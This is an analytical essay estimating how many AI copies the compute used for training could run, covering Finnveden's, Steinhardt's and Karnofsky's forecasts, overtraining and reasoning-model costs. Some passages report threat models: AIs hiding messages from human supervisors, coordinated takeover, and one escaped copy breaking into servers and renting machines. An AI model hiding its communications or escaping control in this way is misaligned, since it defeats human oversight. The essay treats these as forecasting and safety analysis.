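Training data is a bigger problem. A compute-optimal model at 10³⁰ FLOP would need 1,800 trillion training tokens, more than 500 times nostalgebraist's estimate of the useful text on the public internet. Developers could turn to video, private records or text written by other models. If they instead stopped at his 3.2 trillion tokens and used the rest of their compute to make the model larger, the compute used for training could then generate about 10 trillion tokens, or 30,000 copy-years at ten tokens per second. More compute would not raise that total, so the growth in the table continues only while the supply of data grows.

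### Finnveden's lower bound

The formula also doesn't give the amount of training a human-level AI would take. Lukas Finnveden, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, got around this in his 2023 essay *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* by looking for the smallest number of copies the world could end up with.

He put the total speed of the world's AI chips at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second and supposed that people would use at least a quarter of it, 10²¹, to run a human-level AI if they had one. On a fixed stock of chips, the number of copies is lowest when the model is as large as possible. So he assumed that the same chips had spent a whole year training it, at 20 tokens per parameter. He also counted 4 FLOP per parameter for every token instead of 2, because chips do useful work only about half the time. The model then has 1.1 × 10¹³ parameters, and the chips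 can run it at about 23 million tokens per second. (One line of the essay gives the size as 1.6 × 10¹³, which is a slip. The final result uses the right value.)

The simple formula √(30C) gives a higher figure for the same chips, 31 million tokens per second, because it leaves out idle time. Chips that work half the time put half as much compute into training, which makes the model smaller by a factor of √2. They also work only half the time when running that smaller model, so total output falls by a factor of √2, from 31 million to about 22 million tokens per second.

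After a smaller training run, the developer could run fewer copies on its training computers, but more copies could run worldwide. If a developer trained on a hundredth of those chips, its model would be a tenth as large. The training computers could run that model at 2.3 million tokens per second, and the full quarter of the world's chips could run it at 230 million. This is why Finnveden could call 23 million tokens per second a rough lower bound without knowing how large a human-level AI would be.

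He thought a quarter of the world's chips was probably too generous, since many lack the memory to run so large a model efficiently. But many chips unsuitable for training could still run a finished model. The bound also depends on models continuing to need a lot of data, and he warned that it would fail if they learned much more from each example.

The training computers could process far more tokens per second if a task requires long stretches of work before the model gets any feedback. For a model with 10¹⁴ parameters trained for a year, Finnveden's formula gives 200 million tokens per second. If each training example takes an hour of work and training lasts three months, it gives over a trillion token-equivalents per second. The unit is token-equivalents because most of that training would consist of doing things, with little reading.

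### Many mediocre researchers before good ones

Finnveden used the lower bound to predict how AI research would be automated. The world has far fewer than 23 million AI researchers, so if one AI token were worth one second of a researcher's time, AIs would be doing much more research than people. AIs must therefore overtake people earlier, when a token is still worth much less than a second of a researcher's time. He concluded that AI would first change the world through an enormous amount of thinking that was either mediocre by expert standards or specialised.

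Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100,000 AI researchers. AIs producing 23 million tokens per second would match them if each token were worth 1/230 of a second of a researcher's work. Measuring per token makes the required ability look lower than it is. At 50 tokens per second per stream, the same output comes from about 500,000 streams, and each would need to do about a fifth of a researcher's work, which is weak but still useful.

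To make up for weaker thinking, the AIs could reason for much longer than an expert would, split a problem into small pieces for one another, or try many solutions and keep the best. Some systems soon worked this way. A reader of *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* later pointed to a leading system on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, that used a median of 2.6 million tokens per fix. Reading that much text at 5 words per second would take a person four and a half days without a break.

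Another version of the argument doesn't require counting copies. A language model's words cost much less than a researcher's, so a model that has just become competitive with a researcher on cost will use many more words to reach the same result. This version is less sensitive to mistakes about hardware, but it still assumes, as Finnveden acknowledged, that large quantities of weak thinking can replace good thinking. If that assumption is wrong, people will keep doing most of the research until AI understands enough, and AI will then overtake them by a huge margin.

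### Why he thought this would be safer

A model that needs many small steps to do what an expert does in one leaves more for people to inspect. No single token should contain a leap of reasoning that a person couldn't have made, so supervisors could follow the argument as it developed. If a group of such AIs made a good suggestion, there would usually be an explanation that people could understand, because the AIs could hardly have found the idea without one.

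If developers train the whole group for results, the AIs might learn to pass one another strings of numbers that people can't read, or to hide messages in ordinary English. Finnveden had some hope that developers would avoid training the group this way, because large groups of AIs are expensive to run and therefore to train together. Developers could instead reward the AIs for proposals that look good after careful study, without first testing those proposals in the world. This gives an AI less reason to pursue real-world outcomes by any means available, but it is also a serious commercial handicap, since it could mean judging code without running it.

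The AIs might also have very uneven abilities. Where they were far better than people, even the individual steps of their reasoning would be hard to follow. AI might then take over research task by task, with no stage at which many weak systems together could do roughly what a person can. Finnveden didn't expect the safer period to last long in any case. It would help only if people used it to gain time or to make progress on safety.

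He had hoped that developers would avoid training whole chains of reasoning. He later discussed o1 and o3, OpenAI models that reason at length before answering, and guessed that o3 had involved enough of this training to defeat most of that hope. He still thought that the reasoning might stay readable and that people might be able to reward arguments they recognised as good. Whether such models also reduce the number of copies that could be run is a separate question.

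### Other estimates from 2023 and 2024

In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (June 2023), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt estimated that the developer of a hypothetical 2030 language model would have enough compute for it to perform 1.8 million years of work at human speed, with a range from 0.4 million to 10 million. Each copy would work about five times as fast as a person, so 1.8 million copies could each finish a year's work in 2.4 months.

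Steinhardt also expected the copies to pool what they learned. A million of them learning at human speed would gather over 2,500 years of experience a day. *How much is 1.8 million years of work?*, a 2024 essay about his forecast, treats this pooled learning as a result of the speed and number of copies, so the pooling isn't further evidence for a large total.

The 2024 essay *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* based its estimate on existing hardware. With 24,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second from a 70-billion-parameter model, a training cluster could run 1.6 million copies at 30 tokens per second. By the 2N rule, 2,000 tokens per second requires 28 percent of an H100's rated speed, which is plausible. A reader noticed that the essay's text gave a speed of 40 tokens per second per copy, while its calculation used 30. At 40, the cluster could run 1.2 million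 copies.

| Estimate | Main assumptions | Copies | Speed of each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes, 2022 | 10³⁰ FLOP to train, 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run | Several hundred million for a year | Human |
| *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, 2023 | A quarter of the world's AI chips, 20 training tokens per parameter | 500,000 | 50 tokens per second |
| *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, 2023 | The compute of the developer that trains a leading model in 2030 | 1.8 million for a year of work each | 5 times human |
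| *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, 2024 | 24,000 chips, 70 billion parameters | 1.6 million | 30 tokens per second |

At ten tokens per second, Finnveden's figure becomes 2.3 million copies and the 2024 cluster's becomes 4.8 million. The two figures are close, and both are far below Karnofsky's, but Finnveden's is for a model about 160 times larger. The 2024 essay assumes that the ratio of training compute to running compute will be the same for a human-level AI as for a 70-billion-parameter model. A commenter replied that developers train larger models on more data, so the ratio should rise and the estimate is too low. That is right as long as the data exists, but it gives no reason to expect that a single 2024 cluster could train a human-level AI.

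### Parallel work and serial work

A million copies working for a year can't necessarily do what one researcher would do in a million years, because some steps have to wait for others. Suppose a tenth of a project has to be done in sequence and copies can share the rest freely. With 1.8 million copies at five times human speed, the shared part takes almost no time. The sequential part still takes a fifth as long as it would take a person, so the whole project finishes only 50 times faster than it would with one person, and adding more copies would barely change that.

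A developer can run fewer copies at a higher speed. Steinhardt estimated that paying five times as much per FLOP would raise each copy's speed from 5 to 125 times a human's. The same budget would then buy a fifth as much total work and run about 14,000 copies instead of 1.8 million. But a project that can't use more than 14,000 copies at once would finish 25 times sooner.

In 2023 it was hard to tell how fast copies could run. Steinhardt had calculated 1,400 tokens per second for Chinchilla, but warned that he might be off by a factor of ten. The best published figure for PaLM was 34 tokens per second, and GPT-4 usually delivered 20 or fewer. Finnveden guessed 50 for well-optimised future models. A later review of his essay noted that 100 had become common for leading models, and that specialised hardware could run a 405-billion-parameter model at about 1,000, though probably at a much higher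 cost per token. *LLMs can be faster* argues that physics allows much higher speeds, since electronic circuits switch much faster than nerve cells and nothing requires an AI to think at human speed.

Copies can also read much faster than they write, because a model processes all the text in its context at once. Finnveden imagined an AI that splits into ten copies to follow ten lines of thought, has each copy read all the results almost immediately, and then repeats the process. Human teams, by contrast, lose a lot of time telling one another what they have found.

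Experiments are harder to speed up. When Cotra suggested in 2022 that automating AI research could greatly accelerate it, a commenter replied that computing power already limited even many small experiments. Replacing all the human researchers would not shorten the time computers take to run these experiments. The copies and their experiments would also compete for the same chips. A developer who used every chip to run copies would have millions of researchers but no chips left for their experiments, so the number of copies running would probably be well below the maximum.

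### Who would have the computers

Readers of Karnofsky's essay asked whether the training computers would still be available after training. A developer that owns its supercomputer can switch it from training to running copies, but one that rents has to keep paying and might have already spent 99 percent of its money on training.

Karnofsky replied that anyone with twice the resources needed for training would have enough to run a huge number of copies. He granted that training the first such AI might use up all its developer's resources, but argued that investors who had paid for a speculative project would probably pay at least as much again once it had succeeded. Even if they didn't, computing would keep getting cheaper, and someone else would soon have twice the resources.

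His answer seems sound for an AI that is obviously valuable, and the objection isn't very damaging even if he was wrong about the investors. By his figures, a developer with 1 percent of its money left could still run about 3 million copy-years. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* also allows for the developer selling its software to others with chips, or a government seizing it, so who owns the chips affects who controls the copies more than how many there are.

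A more serious objection, raised in another comment, is that all these estimates assume training ends before the copies start work. If an AI had to keep learning to do its job, each copy would need three times as much computation for every token it learned from. And if every copy developed its own parameters, copies could no longer share one set in memory, so the savings from batching would largely disappear. An AI that learned on the job as employees do could cost much more per copy than any of these forecasts assume.

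### Whether a takeover needs so many copies

Karnofsky offered his count as a reason to fear AIs that are no more capable than people. A lower count weakens his argument more in some comparisons than in others. With 17 million copies instead of 300 million, the AIs would still outnumber the staff of Google or Intel by more than fifty to one and the US armed forces by about six to one. But they would be only a third of a percent of the world's working-age population, so describing them as a population in the same range as humanity's would be an exaggeration, at least until they acquired more hardware.

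Having many copies wouldn't be enough on its own either. Cold Takes asks readers to suppose that the AIs coordinate with one another and share the aim of overthrowing humanity, and leaves the reasons they would to later essays. A commenter on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* doubted that a billion copies of a model like GPT-5 would be a single coherent superintelligence. Developers can't merge a million copies that have each learned a different task into one model of the same size that does every task equally well. The commenter also expected copies to have trouble understanding work without its original context, as programmers do with their own code from the night before.

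Karnofsky thought that even a few AIs could be dangerous. If people ran very few copies as a precaution, most of the world's computers would be free for an AI that escaped. One copy might break into some servers, recruit human helpers, earn money and rent more machines, until it had the large population that people had tried to prevent. Karnofsky described this situation with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." The danger in this scenario depends on how many copies the world's hardware could support, and that number is higher for a model that needs less compute to run, however few copies its developer chooses to run.

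## Models made smaller still to cut the cost of serving them

A company with millions of users pays for every token those users send and receive. DeepMind's rule leaves out this cost, so the compute-optimal model is too large for such a company. The company can reach the same loss with a smaller model by training on more text than the rule recommends, and then recover the extra training cost because the smaller model is cheaper to run. Researchers call this overtraining, which means training a model on more text than would make training cheapest.

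### The cheapest model over its whole life

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned DeepMind's problem round. DeepMind had fixed the compute and looked for the lowest loss. They fixed the loss and looked for the model with the smallest total of training and running compute,

6ND + 2NS,

where S is the number of tokens the model will process for its users. If S is zero, the answer is DeepMind's. As S grows, the best model gets smaller and needs more text, because the running cost depends only on N. The method assumes that the developer can guess S before training starts, which is a lot to ask of a company with a new product.

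Under DeepMind's original coefficients, a developer who wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter compute-optimal model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens can save 28 percent of the total compute by training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text. With Epoch AI's corrected coefficients, the same reduction in size requires about 3.0 times as much text and saves about 40 percent. The saving is greater because, under the corrected formula, the larger model is trained on much less text, so running it accounts for more of the total compute.

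Sardana and colleagues concluded that anyone expecting about a billion requests should overtrain. At their average of 285 tokens per request, that is only 285 billion tokens, compared with the trillions used in training. Serving so few tokens still matters because they counted dollars as well as FLOP, and assumed that chips reach 50 percent of their rated speed in training but only 1 percent when generating answers. For the quality of a 70-billion-parameter model and 2 trillion tokens served, the ordinary compute-optimal model uses 1.3 percent more FLOP than the best choice but costs 36 percent more. The 1 percent assumption looks too low for a busy service, since DeepSeek's machines reached about a seventh of their rated speed. The real threshold is therefore probably well above a billion requests.

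### Halving Chinchilla

The corrected formula shows what it would take to match Chinchilla's loss with half the parameters. Chinchilla's extra loss from limited size is 482/N^0.348 = 0.0815, and its extra loss from limited text is 2,085/D^0.366 = 0.0752. At 35 billion parameters the first number rises by a factor of 2^0.348, to 0.1037. To keep the sum the same, the second has to fall to 0.0530, so the text has to grow by a factor of

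(0.0752 ÷ 0.0530)^(1/0.366) ≈ 2.6.

Training a model with half the parameters on 2.6 times the text takes 1.3 times the compute, or an extra 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The smaller model then uses 7 × 10¹⁰ fewer FLOP for each token served, so it saves as much compute as its extra training used after about 2.5 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once put the company's output at about 100 billion tokens a day. At that rate, serving 2.5 trillion tokens would take 25 days.

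The same calculation for other sizes gives:

| Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Training compute, relative to Chinchilla | Tokens served before the extra training pays off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 1 | – |
| 52.5 billion | 1.9 trillion | 1.04 | 0.7 trillion |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 1.3 | 2.5 trillion |
| 21 billion | 13.5 trillion | 2.9 | 11 trillion |
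| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 5.2 | 24 trillion |
| 14 billion | 137 trillion | 20 | 98 trillion |

A model slightly smaller than the compute-optimal size can reach the same loss with little extra training compute. But below about 11 billion parameters, or 15 percent of Chinchilla's size, a model cannot match Chinchilla's loss however much text it is trained on, because its loss from limited size alone exceeds Chinchilla's combined loss from limited size and limited data. The blog Educating Silicon, which also used the corrected coefficients, puts the practical limit at about a fifth of the compute-optimal size.

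The formula may not hold this far from the models DeepMind fitted it to. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling throughout, and scores on tests of ability kept rising, but only the smallest size was trained on 10,000 tokens per parameter. The others stopped at 1,000 or fewer. When they fitted the formula only to the runs of ordinary length, it overestimated how much the additional text would help in the very long ones. The estimate in the 35-billion row, at about 100 tokens per parameter, is therefore fairly safe, but those in the rows below it are probably too optimistic. The experiments also don't rule out a minimum model size, since a model's loss can keep falling and still level off above the target.

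### More copies from the same training budget

Overtraining changes the count of copies as well as their price. With k training tokens per parameter, the training compute is C = 6kN², and the same compute can run the model on 3kN tokens, which works out to

√(1.5kC).

Under a compute-optimal forecast, which uses DeepMind's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, a training budget of C could run the trained model on √(30C) tokens. At 200 tokens per parameter, the model would be smaller, and the same budget could run it on about 3.2 times as many tokens.

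Meta deliberately made its 2023 LLaMA models small. Sardana and colleagues report that the lower cost of running small models inspired the series. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1 trillion tokens and its successor on 2 trillion. In 2024, it trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

Llama 3 also came in a 70-billion-parameter version, the same size as Chinchilla, so the two need the same compute per token to run, leaving attention aside. The compute used to train Llama 3 could run it on 45 trillion tokens, eleven times the figure for Chinchilla. At ten tokens per second, that is about 140,000 copy-years. A compute-optimal model trained with Llama 3's training compute would have had about 230 billion parameters, and the same compute could have run it on only 14 trillion tokens.

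Meta gave up some quality to make Llama 3 cheaper to serve. By the corrected formula, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has the same loss as a compute-optimal model with about 186 billion parameters. Meta therefore used about 1.7 times the training compute needed for that loss, and made each token 2.7 times cheaper to serve. Educating Silicon puts the equivalent model at 260 billion parameters, but it gets that figure by looking up Llama's tokens per parameter in a column that lists total tokens.

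### How much to spend on training and how much on running

Overtraining is one of several ways to trade training compute against the compute needed to run a model. Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated the size of these trade-offs in 2023. Overtraining could cut the compute needed to run a model about fivefold, but would take about 16 times the training compute. Pruning, in which developers repeatedly delete the parameters closest to zero and retrain the rest, had cut the compute needed to run image models tenfold for about five times the training compute. Other techniques save training compute by making the model work longer on each task. Villalobos and Atkinson expected that combining techniques could save a factor of 100 to 1,000, usually less than the product of the separate savings, because methods that work in the same way interfere with each other.

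In one of their examples, a developer matches Chinchilla's performance at a tenth of the running cost by overtraining alone, using a hundred times the training compute. Under the corrected coefficients this is impossible, because overtraining alone can't cut the running cost below 15 percent of Chinchilla's.

Erdil concluded from these exchange rates that a lab should use about as much compute for training as for running its models. Suppose a lab uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for running, and that training with ten times as much compute would cut the running compute tenfold. It could then serve the same users at the same quality with 10 + 10 = 20 units instead of 101.

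The general version needs only a little algebra. Say that β orders of magnitude more training compute save α orders of magnitude of running compute, and call the two amounts T and I. A small step in that direction adds an amount proportional to βT to the training bill and takes an amount proportional to αI off the running bill. At the cheapest point neither direction saves anything, so

βT = αI.

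For overtraining, with β = 1.2 and α = 0.7, training should get about 37 percent of the compute and running 63 percent. A tenfold imbalance would require a far more lopsided exchange rate than any Villalobos and Atkinson found. Altman's figure also fits reasonably well. It comes to about 36 trillion tokens a year, and training a model on 10 trillion tokens takes as much compute as running it on 30 trillion. Epoch AI calls that comparison naive because OpenAI was serving several models of different sizes. It also warns that running models could still take most of the compute once labs have used up every way of reducing the cost.

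If a lab trains all year round and spends equally on training and serving, it already has a fleet of chips serving customers that is about as large as its training cluster. Switching the training chips to serving would roughly double the number of copies it could run. That is a much smaller jump than in forecasts where a training cluster finishes its run and suddenly fills with copies, though the final number of copies is just as high. If the lab instead trained for three months and then served the model for twelve, equal spending would mean a training cluster four times the size of the serving fleet, and switching it over would multiply the number of copies by five.

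Equal spending also requires foresight. A lab that unexpectedly trained a very capable model would have planned its chip supply around ordinary demand, and might well want to divert the chips that serve customers to its own use.

With more chips, a lab can run more copies and also train the model to do more with each unit of running compute. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* expresses this as output proportional to I × T^c, where I is running compute, T is training compute, and c is the number of orders of magnitude of running compute saved by one extra order of magnitude of training compute. If c is 1, doubling both kinds of compute quadruples output. For overtraining, c is about 0.6, so doubling both would triple it. This gain holds only over the range where extra training compute can replace running compute, which for overtraining alone is a factor of about five.

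### Training a small model or shrinking a large one

One critic on the forums disputed that a company with many users should train a small model for longer, because a developer who cares about running costs can compress a model before running it. The critic argued that the developer should look for the best model that fits the running budget, and that this might be a compressed version of a much larger one. In the critic's illustrative example, the large model's loss is 10 percent lower than the small model's, and compression raises it by one or two percent, so the compressed model's loss is still about 8 percent lower.

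*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence against the critic. It compared several models with their pruned or distilled versions and found that the smaller model usually had less ability for its size than the original. But this isn't quite the right test, because a compressed model can be worse for its size than the original and still beat a model of the same size trained from scratch for the same total cost.

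In practice developers seem to have combined the two. Erdil thinks that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, were probably distilled from larger models. A developer that distils a model trains the large one once and then runs copies of the small one. If the large model has r times as many active parameters, the compute used to train it could run the small one on 3rD tokens, where D is the number of tokens the large model was trained on. With r = 8, that is enough for eight times as many copies as the usual estimate of 3D tokens.

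### The shrinking of the leading models after GPT-4

Until 2023 the largest models were still growing. OpenAI never published the size of GPT-4, released that March. The usual figure of 1.8 trillion parameters comes from a leak through the research firm SemiAnalysis, according to *The LLM Parameter Lie* (2026), which puts the number active for any one token at about 280 billion. A month after the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the race for more parameters to the earlier race for faster processor clock speeds, which had come to a dead end, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*.

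By the end of 2024, the leading models had apparently shrunk a great deal. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, inferred this from their speeds and prices. OpenAI was serving GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo had reached at most about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil compared these figures with a model of the speed and cost of running GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it on Nvidia's H200 chips. He estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, within a factor of two, or about an eighth as many as GPT-4. He estimated around 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was slower and more expensive than GPT-4o.

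The speeds are stronger evidence of smaller models than the prices are, because a large model can't generate tokens that fast on the same chips. The open models of the time are further evidence. Meta's Llama 3.3 had 70 billion parameters and Mistral Large 2 had 123 billion, and both did better than the original GPT-4 on a broad set of benchmarks.

Erdil gave several reasons why models shrank. Demand after ChatGPT far exceeded what the labs had planned for, which made overtraining and distillation worthwhile. Models that reason at length before answering generate many more tokens per task, so cheap tokens became more valuable. Labs also began to use training compute to generate better training text, which uses up the compute budget without making the model bigger. They had also made a one-time switch from Kaplan's rule to DeepMind's.

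The early forum prediction was that nobody would have reason to build a larger model for at least a few years. GPT-4 disproved this within twelve months if we count total parameters, but the prediction was much more accurate for active parameters. GPT-4 has 280 billion active parameters, the same as Gopher and about half of PaLM's 540 billion, and the largest Llama of 2024 had 405 billion. Active parameters are the fairer test because DeepMind's rule is about parameters that are used for every token.

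### Whether the models have grown again

Erdil didn't expect the shrinking to last. He gave an 80 percent chance that most models of the next generation, due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a large model, in February 2025, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes general disappointment with it. An analyst at Epoch AI believed that OpenAI itself thought it worse at programming than Anthropic's smaller Sonnet. OpenAI then used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Training models to reason had made it possible to reach the same performance with about a tenth of the compute in the main training run on text, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*.

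For the sizes themselves there are only indirect estimates. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. A fact such as the year somebody founded a small museum can't be worked out, so a model has to store it, and storage takes parameters. Among 93 open models of known size, each tenfold increase in total parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Reading the sizes of closed models off that line gives:

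| Model | Estimated total parameters | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.8 trillion | 0.3–2.7 trillion |
| GPT-5 | 2.0 trillion | 0.6–6.3 trillion |
| Grok-4 | 2.0 trillion | 0.6–6.3 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.0 trillion | 0.9–9.6 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |

Li's first version of these estimates put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the code and found that it raised negative scores to zero, which inflated the scores of small models and so led to overestimates of the size of large ones. They also found that nearly a tenth of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Their corrected estimate for GPT-5.5 was 1.5 trillion, but they didn't claim this was its true size. They took the gap between the two estimates as a sign that the method was fragile.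 Li has since changed the scoring and removed 89 questions.

GPT-4's leaked size provides a check on Li's line. GPT-4's score of 68.6 percent corresponds to roughly 600 billion parameters on that line, a third of the reported figure. GPT-4o's score of 65.4 percent would make it nearly two-thirds of GPT-4's size, whereas Erdil estimated an eighth. The two estimates for GPT-4o can't both be right, and Erdil's evidence from speed seems stronger.

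Still, scores have risen since, to 75.8 percent for GPT-5 without extended reasoning and 82.6 percent for GPT-5.5. On the same line, those scores would make the models about three and eight times the size of GPT-4. Erdil's forecast was therefore probably right, though the ranges for the 2025 models all include GPT-4's 1.8 trillion parameters. By contrast, BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as "small" models scale up* (2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Omdia that the largest models have grown by only about 5 percent a year since 2021, or less than 30 percent in all.

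Newer hardware is a reason to expect models to grow. To produce tokens quickly, a model has to fit in the memory of a few groups of closely connected chips. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, calculates that this allowed about 1.3 trillion parameters on the H100 systems of 2023 and 27 trillion on the racks Nvidia introduced in 2025, at a limit of 80 tokens per second and half a byte per parameter. GPT-4 was over the H100 size limit, which fits with how slow it was. Nesov expects about 10 trillion total parameters to be feasible in 2026 and 240 trillion in 2028.

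Most of that growth would be in experts that aren't used for any given token, so the cost per copy would rise much more slowly. Nesov's 2026 model has 1.3 trillion active parameters and his 2028 model has 7.9 trillion, a sixfold increase, while total parameters grow 24-fold. But the 2026 figure is already nearly five times GPT-4's reported 280 billion. If he is right, the same amount of compute can process only about a fifth as many tokens with the 2026 model as with GPT-4.

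### Cheaper for the same ability

The cost of any fixed level of ability has fallen quickly. Xiao and colleagues tracked this with a measure they call capability density. They trained a series of small reference models, estimated how large a reference model would have to be to match a given model on five benchmarks, and divided that size by the given model's actual size. Among 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, so the number of parameters needed for the same scores halved about four times a year. The published version covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

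Part of this trend comes from overtraining. The method compares every model with a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens, so a model trained on 15 trillion gets a high density even if its developer discovered nothing new. By the corrected formula, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens matches one with 23 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion, which gives it a density of almost three from the extra text alone. Overtraining can't sustain the trend for long, because each further cut in size requires so much more text.

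The trend also doesn't extend to knowledge. Li found that open models of a given size recalled no more obscure facts in 2026 than in 2023, and this result held up in every test Benjamin and Lawrence ran. They are suspicious of the density paper in general but think Li went too far in calling it falsified, since it wasn't designed to measure factual recall. A small new model can therefore match a large old one at mathematics or programming and still recall far fewer facts. This may matter little for copies that do research if they can look things up.

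Prices fell faster than model sizes. Xiao and colleagues found that the price of text from a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the original ChatGPT model, fell by a factor of 267, from $20 per million tokens at the end of 2022 to about 7.5 cents in August 2024. Their density trend accounts for a factor of about 67 over those 20 months. The other factor of four presumably came from better chips, more efficient serving and thinner margins. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* also finds that the dollar cost of a given capability falls rapidly, and argues that expensive new abilities may therefore not stay expensive.

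OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of GPT-3.5. If it was as large as GPT-3, the move to compute-optimal training that followed DeepMind's finding accounts for a factor of about four in the 267-fold price drop, and overtraining to the practical limit accounts for another factor of five. Together they explain a factor of 20 at most. The remaining factor of 13 or more must come from better training text, distillation, lower precision, cheaper hardware and any cut in sellers' profit margins. Compute-optimal training was a one-time gain and overtraining is nearing its limit, so any further fall in the cost of running a copy depends on those other changes.

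## Reasoning models and the computation each copy needs

While tokens were getting cheaper, models began to use many more of them on each task. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reproduces a chart from the announcement that shows o1's scores on a hard mathematics test. The scores rose when OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good answers. They also rose when the finished model used more compute on each question, which researchers call inference scaling.

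Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the compute, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of points. If ten extra points take ten times as much compute per question, twenty take a hundred times as much and thirty take a thousand times as much. OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024, could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. At o3's highest setting, some test tasks cost about $3,000 each.

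More thinking improves results only up to a point. Ord cites Epoch AI's 2023 estimates that ten times as much compute per task helps about as much as three to ten times as much training compute, and that the gains often level off once compute per task has grown by a few factors of ten. Getting past such a plateau takes research and engineering, though the jump from o1-mini to o3 suggests that developers are good at this.

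### Counting finished work

The earlier forecasts counted tokens or running time and treated both as a stand-in for work. Suppose that a model now needs k times as many tokens to do the same piece of work. The compute used to train it still runs it on 3D tokens, but those tokens do only as much work as

3D/k

tokens did before. For a compute-optimal model trained with compute C, the figure is √(30C)/k. With a training budget of 10³⁰ FLOP, the two forecasts shrink as follows:

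| k | Karnofsky's assumptions (copy-years of work) | Compute-optimal model at 10 tokens per second (copy-years of work) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 million | 17 million |
| 10 | 30 million | 1.7 million |
| 100 | 3 million | 170,000 |
| 1,000 | 300,000 | 17,000 |

The number of copies in the last row is too small to compare with an army or a national workforce, but it is still a lot of research labour. The leading AI labs have on the order of 10,000 employees between them, according to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, and not all of those are researchers.

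Attention can make the computation per task rise faster than k. In a plain transformer with a width of 10,000, attention adds about 83 percent to the computation for a 100,000-token answer, so that answer takes about 180 times as much as a 1,000-token one. Newer attention designs reduce this extra computation, and a model that makes many short attempts in parallel mostly avoids it.

Long chains of thought also take time. At 50 tokens per second, 100,000 tokens take 33 minutes, and running other copies on extra chips doesn't shorten that. Parallel attempts finish sooner, but they can't build on one another.

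### A human-level AI at $3,000 a task

A January 2025 forum post applied o3's prices to Karnofsky's scenario of several hundred million copies, and argued that the scenario is much less plausible if the first human-level AIs cost as much to run as o3 at its highest setting. If each of 300 million copies did just one $3,000 task a day, they would cost $900 billion a day. By comparison, the whole AI sector's capital spending for 2026 is perhaps $600 billion, according to Rob Wiblin in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*

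The $3,000 figure is poor evidence of what ordinary work would cost, because it came from a single test at an extreme setting. It shows what a developer could spend on a task.

One reader replied that running a huge number of copies in parallel is a form of inference scaling. A developer can use the same compute for a very large group of typical thinkers or for a few slow geniuses. That is a fair point about work that a group can divide up, but it doesn't fully defend Karnofsky's version, which needs each copy to match a person. If matching a person takes $3,000 of reasoning, the cheaper copies aren't human-level and are closer to Finnveden's mediocre researchers.

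Ord made the general case in October 2025. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had estimated that the chips used to train a leading model could later run "millions" of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. If a developer reaches a new level of ability by using 100 times as much compute on each task, the same chips can do only 1 percent as many tasks as they could with an equally able model that didn't need the extra reasoning. The developer can run a hundredth as many copies, or the same number at a hundredth of the speed, which on Amodei's figures would be between a tenth of human speed and human speed.

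The 1 percent figure is probably too low, because it assumes that the equally able larger model needs no more compute per token than the reasoning model. By the exchange rate that Ord cites, a hundredfold increase in inference compute replaces roughly a ten- to hundredfold increase in training compute. Under DeepMind's rule, a model trained with that much more compute would have three to ten times as many parameters and need proportionally more compute per token. On the same chips, the reasoning model would then do 3 to 10 percent as much work as the larger model. But the larger model's developer would need ten to a hundred times as many chips to train it in the same time, and could run copies on all of them afterwards.

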